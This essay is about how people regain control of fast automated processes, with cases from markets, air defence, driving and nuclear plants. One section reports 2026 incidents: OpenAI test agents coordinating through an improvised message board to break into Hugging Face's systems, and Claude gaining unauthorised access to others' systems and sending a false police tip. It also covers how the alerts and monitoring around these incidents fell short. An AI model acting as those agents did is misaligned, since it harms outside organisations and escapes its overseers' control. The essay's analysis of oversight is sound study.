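Outsiders cannot yet calculate whether other fleets have enough operators for an event like these. In February 2026, US Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies how often people intervene to help their vehicles (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). All seven replied, but none disclosed the figure, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Outsiders need that figure to work out the neglect time in the fan-out formula and how large a surge the companies' operators could handle.

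## Processes that act faster than people can follow

A process runs at machine tempo when it makes consequential changes faster than a person can notice, understand and respond to them. A trading program, for example, can send thousands of orders while someone is still wondering whether the first one was a mistake. An engine computer adjusts the fuel many times a second, but it does not meet this definition because the individual adjustments are not consequential and no driver needs to follow them. A robotaxi that stops in the road and waits for help does not meet it either. It causes trouble, but its situation barely changes, so an operator who gets to it 20 minutes later can still help.

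### Three barriers

At machine tempo, people can fail to take back control for three different reasons.

| Barrier | What goes wrong | Would more staff help? | Would a longer warning help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The harm is complete before anyone can respond | No | Only if the warning comes before the harmful change begins |
| Volume | People can respond, but not to as many decisions as the process makes | Yes, if they can divide the decisions among them | Only in a short burst, by giving time to call people in |
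| Reconstruction | People can stop the process, but cannot work out its state soon enough to run it | Somewhat, though someone still has to put the findings together | Yes, if people use the time to study the process |

Adding staff does not help when a process moves faster than a person can react, because ten people react no faster than one. Even Google's professional test drivers, who took an average of 0.84 seconds to react, would be too late to prevent harm that occurs within half a second.

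The volume barrier arises when a process makes decisions faster than the available people can check them. Suppose a process makes 1,000 decisions a minute and a person needs 20 seconds to check one. Each person can check three a minute, so checking them all takes 334 people, and twice as many if the process doubles its pace. Ten minutes' notice would not reduce the number of people needed, because the decisions keep coming at the same rate.

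The reconstruction barrier matters less if the process can safely stay stopped. The people investigating can then take days, though they lose whatever work the process would have done in the meantime. If it has to keep running, as an aircraft in flight does, they have to understand it while it changes.

### Price moves shorter than a second

Financial markets provide the best measurements of how fast machines act because exchanges time every trade to a fraction of a second. Johnson and colleagues published the best-known study of very short price moves in 2013. A 2012 preprint on the same subject, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, looked for extreme moves in US share prices that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. A move counted if the price went in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%. The preprint reports 18,520 such moves between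 2006 and 2011.

The pattern of events changed abruptly at durations of about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. Nobody could have intervened in the shorter events. The preprint interprets the change as a shift from a market where people and machines interact to one where only machines do.

The timing does not show what caused the events, though. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared them across several years and found that liquidity played the dominant role. A market is liquid when many people are offering to buy and sell near the current price. If few are, a single large order can use up all the nearby offers and push the price a long way. Fast trading programs may therefore make these events hard to stop without being the main reason they happen. The paper also found common patterns in how prices recovered.

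Even when a process is too fast for anyone to intervene, the harm can be small. If a share drops 1% and then recovers, only those who sold in between lose money, and people can sometimes undo that by cancelling the trades. But a medical device or a weapon may do something irreversible in half a second.

### The five-second pause of May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated and reported their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

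At 2:32 pm, a fund manager began using an algorithm to sell a very large number of E-Minis, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. By then, all longer-term sellers together had sold a net 80,000, but longer-term buyers had bought only about 50,000, so short-term traders had to absorb the rest. The official report describes fast trading firms passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, or about 1,900 a second, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

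At 2:45:28, an automatic mechanism at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, more buyers appeared, and the price began to recover.

Five seconds is too short for people to work out why a market is falling, but the pause worked because nobody had to. It broke the chain of programs reacting to each other's trades and gave buyers time to place orders, many of which presumably came from other programs. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later warned that five seconds could be too short if a major news event had caused the fall. People might then need time to work out what the news meant.

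The seller's algorithm sold for 19 minutes, until 2:51, which was six minutes after the pause. A person had time to switch off a single algorithm, so slow reactions cannot explain why it kept going.

The pause also covered only the E-Mini. A second crisis was starting in individual shares, where pausing made matters worse. Many trading firms had systems that paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation before resuming. A single firm can pause without much effect, but so many did at once that hardly any serious offers to buy were left, and some shares traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those of moments before.

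Each firm's pause gave its own staff time to understand the market, but it took away the buyers the market needed.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error that its staff could see but did not stop for 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the staff responded.

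Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and it still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had since moved the counting elsewhere without retesting the function. When the market opened at 9:30 am, the missed server began filling the same orders repeatedly. Knight made 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, from 212 customer orders.

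From 8:01, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function by name, but nobody acted on this warning. The messages had not been designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Counting from the first e-mail, staff had closer to two and a quarter hours than 45 minutes to respond.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account holding them collected trades from several sources. The monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not show the account's $2 million limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

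Knight's technicians then tried to find and fix the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old function on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. They may have assumed that the new code was at fault, which would have been natural because it was the most recent change. In Landman and colleagues' model, they acted on the wrong frame.

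The staff ran into the reconstruction barrier, but they could have disconnected the servers without knowing what was wrong. The SEC order does not give losses minute by minute, but assuming they built up at a steady pace gives a rough idea of how much stopping earlier would have saved.

| Time until Knight disconnects | Unwanted positions | Eventual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
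| 1 minute | $150 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

No person could have kept the account under its $2 million limit, which it would have passed in less than a second. But someone who took a minute to disconnect the system would have prevented about 98% of the loss. This estimate is somewhat high because it assumes a constant rate of loss, and trading is heaviest just after the market opens. Even if the first minute's loss had been several times the average, though, stopping after a minute would still have prevented most of the total.

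If the technicians had disconnected the servers, customers would have had to send their orders elsewhere. The servers usually handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. Nobody had told the technicians when a malfunction justified disconnecting the servers, and the SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on this.

### Air defence and the cost of waiting

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The aircraft also did not reply to the signal used to identify friendly aircraft.

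The British Ministry of Defence's Board of Inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. That is much longer than drivers usually need to take over a car, but the crew had few ways to check the computer's classification. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poorer picture of the airspace than other units. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

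The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. More time would have helped, unlike more people in the control station. But if the target had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically, a design meant for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were few enemy missiles and a great many friendly aircraft, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

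Newer military systems can produce more targets than people can review carefully. In 2024, the Israeli–Palestinian magazine +972 reported on a program called Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One of the magazine's anonymous sources in Israeli intelligence said that an officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military disputed the report and said that it used such systems only to help analysts.

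If the 20-second figure is right, an officer could approve 180 targets an hour. Twenty seconds could be enough for a reviewer with independent evidence at hand. But confirming that someone is a man provides almost no evidence that the program has identified a militant.

### When OpenAI's staff noticed

AI agents are AI models that use software tools and carry out long tasks by themselves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Readers can use OpenAI's technical report on the incident to compare the agents' actions with the timing of people's responses.

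| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Investigated, and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal service failed, and another alert followed | Took the service offline and made changes; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Did not yet know |
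| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | An alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI | Investigated, and soon stopped the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the tests to Hugging Face | Informed Hugging Face and began containing the damage |
| 23–29 July | Checks continued | Shut down the family of models involved, including one version found only on the 29th |

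OpenAI's staff did not recognise the intrusion until a week after it had ended, so the harm was complete before they could respond. But speed was not the reason they failed to stop it, because the first alert came two weeks before the intrusion, and one internal team had seen an agent use an improvised message board in late May. When staff decided to act, on 19 and 20 July, they halted the tests within about a day.

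OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July, and acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Stopping the tests on 27 June would have prevented the intrusion only if they had stayed off until someone understood the problem. OpenAI did interrupt the activity on 5 July, but it resumed testing two days later.

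The scale helps to explain why the pattern was hard to see. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. About 700 agents went on to take part in the attack.

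On average, that is one message or file every six or seven seconds. If a person could read each in ten seconds, two people on duty at a time could have kept up, at least outside the busiest hours. So the volume was less of a barrier than the totals suggest, but only for someone who already knew where to look. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the messages were hard for an outsider to follow.

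Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner. It reported on 16 July that it had detected it earlier that week, after the attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

The attack was also slower than "machine speed" suggests. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed, between 9 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That averages one action every 25 seconds, which would give a driver or pilot plenty of time to respond. The defenders' problem was picking out the few actions that mattered, and Hugging Face mentions the volume of evidence they had to interpret as well as the attack's speed.

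### How long it took to work out what had happened

Reconstructing events took hours for some questions and days for others. Hugging Face used AI to analyse its log of the attack, and within hours it had worked out the timeline and which credentials the attackers had touched. It estimates that this would usually take days. It lost some time at first because commercial AI models refused to process the attack data, so it switched to a model it could run itself. OpenAI needed about a day after the alert of 19 July to link its tests to Hugging Face, and nine more days to find the last version of the models that it wanted to shut down.

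Finding out why the agents had acted as they did took much longer. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over nearly three weeks and had about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. METR published the results on 26 August, more than six weeks after the intrusion ended, and had not tried to examine everything. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

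The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. This helped with the volume but brought back a problem Bainbridge described in 1983. The investigators had to supervise one automated system to learn what another did.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns four tests in which Anthropic's AI model Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. By the end of July, an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three of these incidents. It missed the fourth, which dated from January, because it had left out the set of transcripts containing it. Anthropic found that incident in August.

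Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further incidents as serious as those four. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to review the 9.2 million. Hiring more people is not realistic at that scale, so the result depends on how well the automated scan works. The scan found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it would have caught similar ones, but it could have missed a different kind of incident.

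In a more ordinary case, a Claude model that was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July 2026. The police did not know this until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, a date reported by CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). US authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

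No person stopped the tip. It did little harm because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of incident and several others, whose effects Anthropic considers minimal. In response, Anthropic cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

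In most of these cases, people took days or months to notice the problem and far less time to act once they had. Experiments with drivers and pilots mostly leave out the time needed to notice, because an alarm or a sudden event alerts participants. The cases include only incidents that companies found and disclosed, so they are not a representative sample. Including incidents that nobody has noticed would make the typical delay longer.

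### Is it enough to stop the process?

These cases can support the view that human control over processes running at machine speed exists only in name. A person may have the authority to take over, and a button for doing so, but still be unable to change the outcome. Nobody can intervene in a price crash that lasts half a second. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target will mostly approve what the program suggests, and the officer's signature then mainly determines who is blamed.

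People do not have to match a process's speed to control it. A train passenger can pull the emergency brake without being able to drive the train. At Knight Capital, one person with permission to disconnect the servers could have prevented nearly all the loss while understanding almost nothing about what was going wrong.

People do not have to check every decision to notice that a process has gone wrong, either. If a share q of its decisions are faulty and a person checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is

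1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 5% of decisions are faulty, checking 60 at random will find at least one fault 95% of the time, whether the process has made a thousand decisions or a billion. At 20 seconds per decision, one person can do this in 20 minutes. But if only one decision in 10,000 is faulty, the same check finds a fault 0.6% of the time. Sampling therefore works for an error that repeats, like Knight's, but not for a single terrible mistake among many good decisions, like the Patriot's.

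The reply also assumes that people will stop the process before they understand what is wrong. This goes against most people's instincts, and often against their employer's interests, because most alarms turn out to be harmless. A rough rule is to stop when

p × L > C,

where p is the chance that something is seriously wrong, L is the further harm the process would do while people investigate, and C is the cost of stopping it. At Knight, a ten-minute investigation let losses grow by about $100 million. If a ten-minute stop had cost $1 million (an invented figure), stopping would have made sense with only a 1% chance of a serious fault. Knight's senior staff could see the positions growing, so they had much stronger grounds than that.

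The rule is harder to apply when nobody knows how large L is. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff could estimate what they would lose by interrupting a test, but they had no precedent for the harm that agents could do by continuing. There was still fairly little to lose by stopping, since no customer depended on the test.

For the Patriot crew, C might have been their own lives. An aircraft can't safely be switched off in flight either, and if every trading firm stops at once, the market loses its buyers. In such cases a person has to keep the process going in some form, which again requires knowing what state it is in. The reply works best when stopping the process endangers no one and the harm builds gradually enough for a slow human response to prevent most of it.

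Redirecting a process takes more understanding than stopping it. Knight's technicians tried to redirect theirs by removing the new code, and they made the problem worse. A stop also has to reach every part of the process. OpenAI was still finding versions of its models to shut down nine days after it began containing the incident, and the flash-crash pause halted trading in one product while the crisis spread to others.

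If harm comes too fast for a person to intervene, an automated system has to stop the process. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that blocks certain dangerous actions by its models before they take effect, ends the task and then alerts a human. Because the action has already been blocked, that person can take as long as they need to decide whether the stop was right and whether the task should start again.

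## Designs that give people time to re-enter

Designs can give people more time to decide by warning them earlier, slowing the process down, or holding it in a safe state when nobody responds. They can also keep people familiar enough with the process that they need less time to take over. Most designs cannot give people unlimited time, and all of these approaches have drawbacks and fail in some conditions.

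### Earlier warning

The simplest way to give drivers more time is to issue the takeover request sooner, but researchers disagree about how much sooner. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compare, the recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers in those studies took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, which leaves an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. A typical driver would therefore make the first deliberate input in less than a third of the recommended time and have the rest to understand the road and steady the car.

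The 6-second figure summarizes researchers' advice and does not measure what drivers need. The studies also had different aims. In one, researchers accepted 10 seconds as a compromise between safety and efficiency. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. A third tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 was the shortest that met its collision target.

An average buffer is also a poor measure of how much time slow drivers have. In the earlier log-normal example, takeover times had a mean of 3 seconds and a 99th percentile of 8.1 seconds. A 9-second budget gives the average driver a 6-second buffer, but the budget would have to be about 14 seconds to give 99% of drivers at least that much.

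Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. More time helps up to a point, after which drivers may mistake the early request for a false alarm or find the wait annoying. The evidence for this decline is weaker. They count comfort and efficiency as part of the outcome, and they expect safety to stay high even when the budget is too long. They have not yet measured the curve and suggest doing so with simulator experiments.

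In a small study, *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues compared 5 seconds' notice of a handover with 50. Sixteen drivers sat in a simulated motorway jam while the car drove itself at 40 mph, and they could not take control early. The traffic cleared just before the handover, so there was no emergency, but the car was going too slowly for the open road.

In the first minute of manual driving, drivers averaged 63.9 mph after the long notice and 60.7 mph after the short one, and the gap had mostly closed by the end of the minute. Pampel and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers with more notice understood the new conditions sooner. That is plausible, but they did not measure situation awareness directly, and faster driving is not necessarily better. How drivers scanned the road did not differ clearly between the long and short notice.

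After the short notice, drivers who had been free to watch the road took up to 25 seconds to settle in their lane. Surprisingly, drivers who had been playing *Tetris* on a tablet showed no such unsteady period. The game may have kept them alert, or the other drivers may have been turning the wheel to try to switch the automation off. The study had only 16 participants, so the difference could also be chance.

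Because drivers differ so much, Liang and colleagues favour an adaptive time budget, in which the car predicts how long the driver will take to regain control and adds a buffer. They consider the best-established predictors to be where the driver is looking and whether their hands are free. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) suggest varying the type of warning as well as the budget. They would use longer budgets and a windscreen display for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and shorter budgets and a lower display for hazards in simple surroundings.

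A car cannot warn the driver about something it has not detected, however well it predicts the driver. In one of Gomaa and colleagues' simulated situations, the request to take over came 250 metres before a construction site. A car covers that distance in 6.9 seconds at 130 km/h and in 11.3 seconds at 80 km/h. Once the car has detected a situation it cannot handle, it can give the driver more time only by slowing down.

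### Safe holding when nobody responds

A driver who has fainted cannot take over however long the warning is, so *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires a car that keeps its lane by itself to have a way of stopping. The regulation applies on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. Its term for a takeover request is a "transition demand".

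| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Keeps driving, and stops showing films or other distractions on its own screens |
| Within 4 s | Makes the warning more insistent |
| After 10 s at the earliest | Begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |
| Until it stops | Brakes, normally at no more than 4.0 m/s² |
| After it stops | Stays where it is until the driver moves it |

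If the car or its automation fails severely, the manoeuvre may start at once. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, even if the driver does nothing.

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) and does not slow down during the first 10 seconds after a takeover request. It covers 361 metres in that time, and braking at 4.0 m/s² takes another 36.1²/(2 × 4.0), or 163 metres. The car stops after about 19 seconds and 524 metres, so the request for a planned event must come at least that far ahead. At 60 km/h, the same calculation gives about 14 seconds and 200 metres.

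Ten seconds is longer than most simulator studies allow. It would have been enough for Samuel and colleagues' drivers to spot hidden hazards, but not for distracted drivers to check a side mirror and the speedometer. However, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself if a crash is imminent, so the car, not the driver, would be responsible for avoiding the broken-down vehicle in Zeeb and colleagues' experiment.

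The regulation also addresses that experiment's main finding, that drivers are physically ready to take over before they are mentally ready. Before the car hands over control during a takeover request, it must confirm that the driver is holding the wheel and is attentive, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors. This would catch someone who grabs the wheel while still reading a phone, but it would not have helped the drivers on Victor and colleagues' test track who looked straight at an obstacle and hit it.

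The car also has to check that the driver is awake. It must find at least two signs within the past 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate movement. If it cannot, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 more seconds it asks the driver to take over. A driver who dozes off should therefore get a warning well before the motorway ends. It is harder to decide whether a groggy driver should then be allowed to take over, because open eyes are enough to pass the gaze test.

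Stopping can also be hazardous. A car that cannot change lanes during the manoeuvre stops in its own lane, where someone may run into it or it may block an ambulance, as the robotaxis did in San Francisco. The sequence starts only if the car detects that it has reached a limit.

Newer UN rules extend the approach to automated driving in general. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted Regulation 185 and a parallel global technical regulation, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an account by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. A system that depends on a person as its fallback must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state.

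Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026) says the new rules cover Level 3 and above. They fix fewer tests in advance than older vehicle rules do. Manufacturers must argue, with evidence, that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and then monitor it on the road. This flexibility suits takeovers because no single number of seconds is right for every driver and road, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reviews the manufacturer's argument. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

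### The retreat from Level 3

These rules come as the best-known makers of Level 3 cars are dropping the technology. Level 3 cars had reached customers in only a few places. Honda leased a small number in Japan from 2021, Mercedes-Benz began sales in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada, and BMW followed in Germany in 2024. In December 2025, China approved two models for limited use in Beijing and Chongqing.

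Mercedes and BMW are both dropping Level 3 for now, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. BMW plans to stop offering it on the 7 Series, 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) reports. The same report says Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready, then shelved it. Stellantis says the technology is available but acknowledges that no product reached the market.

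The reasons are mostly commercial. Mercedes dropped the feature from new cars in the United States because it was too limited for real conditions, according to Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США*. Analysts cited by 凤凰网 point to high costs and to how rarely owners could use it. A company that makes a Level 3 system is also responsible for the driving while the system is active, and has to pay for the backup hardware and testing this requires.

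In its place, Mercedes is launching a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) reports that it will arrive in Germany at the end of 2026 and in the United States during 2027. Mercedes requires drivers to be ready to take over at all times. *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia) notes that the company classes its new city-driving system as Level 2. The United Nations regulation on this kind of driver assistance keeps responsibility with the driver.

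On paper, this gives drivers less time to take back control. A Level 3 driver normally gets at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop itself, while a Level 2 driver may get no warning. Drivers who are watching the road do need less time on average, as carmakers can point out, but Level 2 depends on people supervising a very reliable system for hours, which they tend to do badly. I expect hands-free driving at 130 km/h to make supervision even harder, though nobody seems to have compared the two arrangements in similar traffic.

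### Slowing or pausing the process

Financial exchanges can give people time by halting trading. US exchanges have two main kinds of halt. A market-wide halt stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, trading ends for the day. The other kind pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way.

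A 15-minute halt, unlike the five-second pause of 2010, gives people enough time to read the news, check their positions and decide what to buy.

The market-wide rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group set up by the exchanges reported in 2021 that the halts seemed to have calmed trading without causing harm. The index did not go on to fall 13% on any of those days, though it still closed about 12% down on 16 March. The exchanges were judging their own rule, however, and no one can know how prices would have moved without a halt.

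Trading halts worked much worse in China. In January 2016, it introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day. On the fourth day, it hit the first limit within 15 minutes of opening and the second within minutes of reopening. Regulators then suspended the rule.

The two limits were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell had a strong reason to sell before the market closed. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how a halt can lower prices and make them more volatile as they near the limit. So if people can see a pause coming and lose by waiting, the pause can speed up the process it is meant to slow.

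Halting trading in a single share gives people time to think about it, but can also remove information they need to price other products. According to SEC staff, there were 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds on 24 August 2015. Many of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, whose value depends on the shares they hold. When some of those shares were not trading, dealers could not easily work out what a fund was worth, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

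Nuclear engineers have gone further and tried to remove the need for a quick response. A plant's grace period is how long it stays safe without any action by its staff. German safety rules, for example, require plants to cope with the accidents they are designed for without operator action in the first 30 minutes. If operators need 12 minutes to diagnose the problem and start a pump, as in the earlier example, a 30-minute deadline gives them a margin of +150%.

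Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours after an accident without operators or outside electricity. Water flows from tanks by gravity, and heat escapes through the steel wall of the containment vessel while more water runs down the outside. Staff have to top up the water after three days, which gives several shifts and outside experts time to study the problem. The evidence that this works comes mainly from calculations and scaled-down test rigs, since accidents of this kind are rare.

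A grace period protects a plant if its operators do nothing, but they can still intervene wrongly. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps automatically began sending water to the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water and cut the flow within minutes. Part of the core melted. Like Knight's technicians, they had intervened before they understood the situation.

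An aircraft cannot pause in this way because its wings need moving air to produce lift. The nearest equivalent is a steady state that needs little attention, such as the memorised nose angle and thrust that the crew of Air France 447 did not use. This gives the crew minutes, for as long as the fuel lasts, but someone or something has to keep flying the aircraft. Garmin's Autoland system, which US regulators first certified in 2020, can land some small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. It is much closer to a minimal-risk manoeuvre than to a pause, and it needs working sensors and a suitable runway.

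An attacker does not pause when the defence does, which is why waiting was so risky for the Patriot crew in 2003. An enemy who knew what triggered a pause could also trigger one on purpose. Commanders can still restrict automatic fire to periods or directions in which they expect missiles. This reduces the number of rapid decisions but does not give people more time for the ones that remain.

### Returning control in stages

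If the process cannot wait, designers can try to reduce the time people need. One way is to return control in steps, so that drivers do not have to look for traffic, choose a lane and steady the car all at once.

A system can first give a warning that does not yet require action. Van der Heiden and colleagues (2017) had people use a phone in a driving simulator and gave some of them an extra sound 20 seconds before the handover. Those drivers put the phone task aside earlier and looked at the road more before they had to take control. But an early warning makes the interruption longer, and drivers who hear one on every trip may learn to ignore it.

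The last step can be a gradual reduction in steering support. United Nations rules allow this after a Level 3 handover, so the driver can get used to steering again. But they forbid the car from switching automatically to a mode that keeps steering or controlling speed continuously, which could leave the driver unsure who is driving. Gradual reduction has a milder form of the same weakness, because while the car is still helping, the driver cannot feel exactly what the road requires and may discover it only when the help ends.

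Letting drivers choose when to take back control also seems to help. Pampel and colleagues cite work by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers who set their own pace kept better control of their lane. This works for a planned handover, such as one before a motorway exit, but not for a fault that leaves the driver five seconds to respond.

### Displays that show state and recent changes

People can take over faster if they already know what the automation is doing. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) added a symbol to a simulated car's display that appeared when the automation was uncertain. When the automation then failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision. They also understood the system's limits better and trusted it more. The symbol appears only if the automation detects its own uncertainty, so it does not help when the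 automation fails without detecting a problem.

Someone returning to a process also needs to know what has changed. St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) compared two ways of showing this in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, using a simulated military display. People caught up better with a list of the important changes than with a fast replay of what they had missed. People watching a replay still have to find the changes themselves.

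Both kinds of display can fail by showing too much. Knight's staff had 97 e-mails about the fault in their system, and the pilots of Air France 447 had a screen full of messages that left out the cause. A list of changes is useful only if its designer has correctly judged which changes matter, and a process running at machine speed can add entries faster than anyone can read them.

### Partial involvement and regular manual operation

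People who stay involved while the automation works should have less to catch up on when they take over, and in Endsley and Kiris's navigation task they did. Physical involvement alone helps much less, since the drivers who crashed on Victor and colleagues' test track had their hands on the wheel.

Involving operators in decisions can slow down routine work, as it did for Kaber and Endsley's students. A company that bought automation to save labour may not want to pay an operator to make decisions the computer could make alone.

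The alternative is to let the automation do the whole job but switch it off regularly. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. As in Parasuraman's 1993 experiment, people did two tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines, and at first they missed most of the system's failures. Some of them then monitored the engines themselves for 10 minutes. When the automation came back on, they caught significantly more of its failures than people whose automation had stayed on throughout.

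That is a large benefit for 10 minutes' work, but people had three tasks instead of two during those minutes. Manual periods are best when people have little else to do and, as Merat and colleagues' experiment suggests, when people expect them.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) offers evidence over a longer period, from 126 airline pilots who flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The study compared existing groups, so other differences between them may have contributed. Still, it suggests that hand-flying skill needs more upkeep than Casner and colleagues' results alone imply.

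Practice helps most when it covers the skills people will need when the automation fails. The pilots Casner and colleagues studied struggled most with keeping track of their position, and flying more approaches by hand with the navigation computer still on would not have fixed that. The co-pilots of Air France 447 needed practice at high altitude, where airliners normally have to use automatic altitude control because other aircraft cruise only 1,000 feet above and below. Pilots therefore have to get most of that practice in a simulator, which costs money and takes time away from flying. Training for surprise can make practice somewhat less predictable, but its results are mixed, as described earlier.

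Practice cannot make up for a shortage of people, either. NATS staff could not have entered all the flight plans by hand, however well they had practised.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Main effect | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier or adaptive warning | Lengthens the time available | The automation detects its limit late, or people ignore the warning |
| Slowing the process | Lengthens the time available | The process has to keep its speed |
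| Trading halt | Lengthens the time available | Traders rush to sell before it, or it hides prices that others need |
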